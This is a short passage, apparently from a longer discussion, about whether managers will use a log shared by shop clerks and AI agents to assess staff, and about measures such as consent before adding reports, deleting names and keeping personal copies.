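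Staff don't always stop relying on a record that managers use to assess them. Zeta's managers used their log to assess specialists, and the staff still relied on it after two years. But nobody seems to have followed a record shared by people and AI agents long enough to see what managers do with it. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that managers will eventually use whatever the record contains.

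The shop can make misuse harder by requiring the clerks' agreement before anyone adds a report about them, and by deleting names instead of just hiding them. Deletion could also hurt Colin, who might one day need the record to show that he never saw the message. The clerks could keep their own copies of entries about themselves, as each user of The Coordinator did. A shop whose managers change often might do better to leave the clerks' names out from the start, even though it will sometimes be unable to find out who approved a refund.
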